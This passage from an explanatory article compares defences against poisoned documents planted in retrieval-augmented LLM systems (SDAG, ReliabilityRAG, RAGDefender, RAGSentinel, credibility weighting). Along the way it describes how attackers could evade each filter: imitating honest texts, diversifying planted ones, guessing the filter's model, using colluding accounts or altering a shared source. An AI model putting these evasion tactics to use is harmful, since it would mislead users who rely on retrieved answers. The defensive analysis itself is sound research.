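Dekel and colleagues had five planted texts to choose from for each question. Under SDAG, the text closest to the honest documents in the retriever's embedding space succeeded 23% of the time, and the farthest one 15%. With two other retrievers, the near and far texts succeeded equally often against Llama. But when the researchers grouped the questions by whether the planted text lay outside the spread of the honest ones, the texts outside it succeeded less often with all three retrievers. With E5, they succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 16% for the texts inside it.

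So an attacker benefits from imitating the honest documents, which also makes the planted text harder to spot as an outlier.

#### The loss without an attack

Dekel and colleagues also gave the models HotpotQA questions with only the documents needed to answer them. Llama answered 78% correctly with ordinary attention and 71% with SDAG. With SDAG, the model could still combine facts from different documents, because the tokens after the documents can attend to all of them. Accuracy probably fell because the model was trained with ordinary attention.

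They then fine-tuned Llama with the mask on 1,000 HotpotQA examples, and its score rose to 92%. Two other models, Qwen and Mistral, recovered their smaller losses and ended one point above their scores with ordinary attention. Fine-tuning evidently reverses the losses caused by the mask, but these results don't show that the mask is better than ordinary attention for harmless documents, because the models with ordinary attention weren't given the same fine-tuning.

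### Filtering by agreement

Other methods remove suspect references and then give the remaining ones to the model in an ordinary prompt. The model can still combine facts from them, but if an adversarial reference gets through the filter, nothing limits its influence.

#### ReliabilityRAG

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for the largest group of references that don't contradict one another. Their system

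1. has the model answer from each reference alone;
2. uses a second model to judge, for every pair of answers, whether they contradict each other;
3. finds the largest set of references without a contradiction between any two of them;
4. if several sets are equally large, picks the one whose references the search engine ranked higher;
5. answers the question from that set.

Ten references make 45 pairs to judge and 1,024 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. In one example with five references, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} are equally large, and the system picks {1, 2, 3} because reference 3 outranks reference 5.

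If the contradiction test never made a mistake and fewer than half of the references were adversarial, the system would keep exactly the honest ones. For an imperfect test, Shen and colleagues prove that if at most one fifth of the references are adversarial and the test's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping an adversarial one shrinks towards zero as the number of references grows.

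The theorem sets strict limits on the error rates. With eight honest references out of ten, the rate at which the test wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below 6.25%, and with sixteen out of twenty, below 3.1%. The model Shen and colleagues use for the test gets about 9% of sentence pairs wrong on a standard benchmark and 30% on a deliberately hard one. These figures aren't directly comparable with the limits, because the benchmarks cover more than spotting contradictions, but they give little reason to assume that the theorem's conditions hold in practice.

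In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a contradiction filter of this kind removed 42% of clean documents and took about 7 seconds per question without a graphics processor. Some honest references disagree. For the question about where Michael Jordan studied, the filter would treat the athlete's and the scientist's universities as a contradiction and drop one of two valid answers. It can also miss an attack that splits a false claim across two documents, since neither document alone contradicts anything.

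#### RAGDefender

RAGDefender assumes nearly the opposite, that planted documents resemble each other more than legitimate ones do. It groups the retrieved documents by similarity and shared terms, estimates how many are adversarial, and removes that number of documents, choosing the ones closest together. Dekel and colleagues compared it with SDAG on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then accuracy.

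| Planted documents | Ordinary attention | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41%, 33% | 17%, 37% | 33%, 28% | 17%, 31% |
| 1 of 10 | 36%, 35% | 10%, 37% | 18%, 35% | 6%, 31% |
| 2 of 5 | 52%, 25% | 39%, 23% | 19%, 35% | 16%, 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 47%, 27% | 24%, 28% | 19%, 35% | 12%, 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 55%, 20% | 43%, 20% | 20%, 38% | 14%, 34% |

RAGDefender did best in the setting where SDAG did worst. With three planted documents in ten, it lowered the attack's success rate from 55% to 20% and nearly doubled accuracy. With one in five, it lowered the success rate only a little, and accuracy fell from 33% to 28%. On HotpotQA, one planted document in five succeeded 70% of the time with RAGDefender and 68% without it. A single planted document has no similar planted document for the filter to match it with, so the filter probably removed legitimate documents that resembled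 each other. This doesn't explain why RAGDefender did so much better with one planted document in ten.

Kumar and Sahaym found that RAGDefender removed 5.7% of clean documents and took only 19 milliseconds per question, much less time than a contradiction filter takes. But if several newspapers printed the same agency report, their articles would look alike too, so RAGDefender could remove good evidence.

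#### RAGSentinel

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, compare references inside a second, openly available model. They record this model's internal state just before it would answer, once with the question alone ($h_0$) and once with each reference added ($h_i$). The difference $h_i - h_0$ shows how the reference shifts the state. After some cleaning, which includes subtracting the average shift, each reference has a vector $z_i$. The system then finds their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

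$$c = \arg\min_x \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert x - z_i \rVert$$

For points on a line, this is the ordinary median. If three honest references are at 1, 2 and 3 and two adversarial ones are at 100, the median is 3 and the average is 41.2. Adversarial references can move the average any distance, but as long as they are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest references.

RAGSentinel scores each reference by how far its direction differs from the median's and from those of the reference's nearest neighbours, then removes the outliers. It passes on at most half of the references, so with ten it always discards at least five, even when there is no attack. It needs one run of the second model for each reference and one for the question. Quan and colleagues report low attack success rates and accuracy close to that of an undefended system on three test sets, including HotpotQA.

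They also prove that the filter removes all adversarial references if the honest ones are a majority and point in similar directions, and every adversarial one points in a clearly different direction. They state that some false documents may not meet the last condition. Dekel and colleagues found that planted documents work better when they are close to the honest ones, which suggests that effective attacks may not meet it either, though they measured closeness in different vectors.

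Quan and colleagues argue that attackers can't control how a false claim shifts the model's state, and assume that attackers have no access to the second model. Since any public model can serve as the second model, an attacker could guess which one the operator chose and test texts on it. An operator who relies on this filter should keep the choice of model secret and evaluate the filter against attackers who guess correctly.

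### Weighting by source credibility

These filters treat all sources as equally credible, except when ReliabilityRAG breaks a tie. A system can also give better sources more weight. If there are two possible answers, the sources err independently, and a source is right with probability p, the best weight for its vote is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An official register that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and a blog that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The register outweighs seven blogs that agree with each other, but not eight. A source that is right half the time gets a weight of zero.

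Weights can come from outside the retrieved text. Shen and colleagues suggest using the number of links or citations a page has, or a learned reliability score. When there are too many references to check every set, their system draws several smaller samples in which more reliable references appear more often, and combines the results.

In an ordinary prompt, a designer could multiply the attention to each document by a credibility score. Suppose one attention head gives a planted document a weight of 0.6 and each of four honest ones 0.1. If the planted document has a credibility score of 0.2 and the others have 1, the planted document's weight falls to 0.12 out of a total of 0.52, or 23%. This only works if the head affects the answer, and experiments that changed attention to retrieved passages have so far changed results very little.

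Getting the credibility scores is harder. A system could estimate them from how often each source agrees with the others, but sources that collude can then raise their own scores. Suppose one attacker controls three accounts that always make the same false claims, while two honest accounts always tell the truth. Each false account agrees with two of the other four and each honest account with only one, so the attacker's accounts get higher scores.

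Even a score based on verified facts can fail. A site's owner can answer hundreds of harmless questions accurately and lie about the one that matters, or someone else can take over the site. A new, honest source has no record. Scoring each source also assumes that one person can't easily pose as many sources. Kumar and Sahaym tested a filter that tracks trust in each source, but they leave preventing such fake identities to whatever system issues the identities.

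### What no rule can decide

All these rules need some assumption about which references to believe. Suppose five references say that a bridge opened in 1931 and five say 1932. There are two possible situations. In the first, 1931 is true and an attacker wrote the five references for 1932. In the second, 1932 is true and an attacker wrote the other five. The argument that no rule can settle this has three premises:

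1. The rule sees only the question and the text of the references.
2. The attacker can write references that look just like honest ones.
3. Either group could be the attacker's.

If all three hold, the ten texts are identical in both situations and only the true answer differs, so the rule must behave the same way in both. A rule that always answers 1931 is right in the first situation and wrong in the second. A rule that answers 1931 with probability p is right with probability p in the first and 1 − p in the second, so its probability of being right can't be above one half in both.

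The same problem arises when the split is uneven. If six references give 1931 and four give 1932, a majority vote is right only if the four are the false ones. Relying on the vote therefore means assuming that false references are in the minority, and nothing in the ten texts can confirm that.

This argument doesn't apply to a real system when one of the premises is false. The first premise is false if the system has outside evidence, such as an archive, a signed document, or knowledge the model gained in training. Search rank may count too, but the papers disagree about it. Xiang and colleagues treat rank and timestamps as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them, while Shen and colleagues rely on rank because search engine developers have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the difference seems to reflect a judgement about how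 well a particular search engine resists manipulation, which may well differ between Google and a company's own document store.

The second premise is false when planted texts look different from genuine ones, as they do in many experiments. RAGDefender benefits from this difference, but an attacker can make the planted texts more varied. The third premise is false if something limits how many references an attacker can get retrieved, such as the difficulty of getting several sites to the top of a search ranking at once.

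A defense may fail even when adversarial references are a minority, because irrelevant references don't help the honest side. Xiang and colleagues point out that the useful honest references have to outnumber the adversarial ones. Suppose two of ten references give the right answer, five are irrelevant, and three are adversarial and agree with each other. The adversarial answer wins the vote 3 to 2, although only 30% of the references are adversarial. ReliabilityRAG would also fail if the irrelevant references contradicted neither side, because they could form a consistent set of eight with the adversarial references but only seven with the correct ones.

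#### A correct lone source

Suppose nine references still name a released player's old team and one, published this morning, corrects them. RobustRAG's vote is 9 to 1 for the outdated answer, which would survive the replacement of any three references. The proof guarantees that the answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one. (Certified accuracy counts such a question as a failure, but the researchers can do this only because they know the right answer.)

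ReliabilityRAG would keep the nine, even if the correction ranked first, because rank only breaks ties. RAGSentinel would probably remove the correction as an outlier. SDAG doesn't count references, so the model might still follow the correction, particularly if the prompt included the dates.

#### Copies that look independent

Copied pages cause a different problem. The proofs cover a limited number of changed references, but an attacker may be able to exceed that limit by altering one source that several pages copied. The 7-to-2 vote is safe against two replaced references. Suppose, though, that three of the seven correct pages took their information from one press release. They look independent because each has its own wording and publisher. If someone alters the press release and the pages update, all three votes change and the correct answer loses 4 to 5.

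An operator who knew about the shared source could group the three pages and give them one vote. The count would then be 5 to 2, and the majority would hold if one source were altered (4 to 3) but not if two were (3 to 4). The operator has to learn about the shared source from other evidence, such as publication records or links between the pages.
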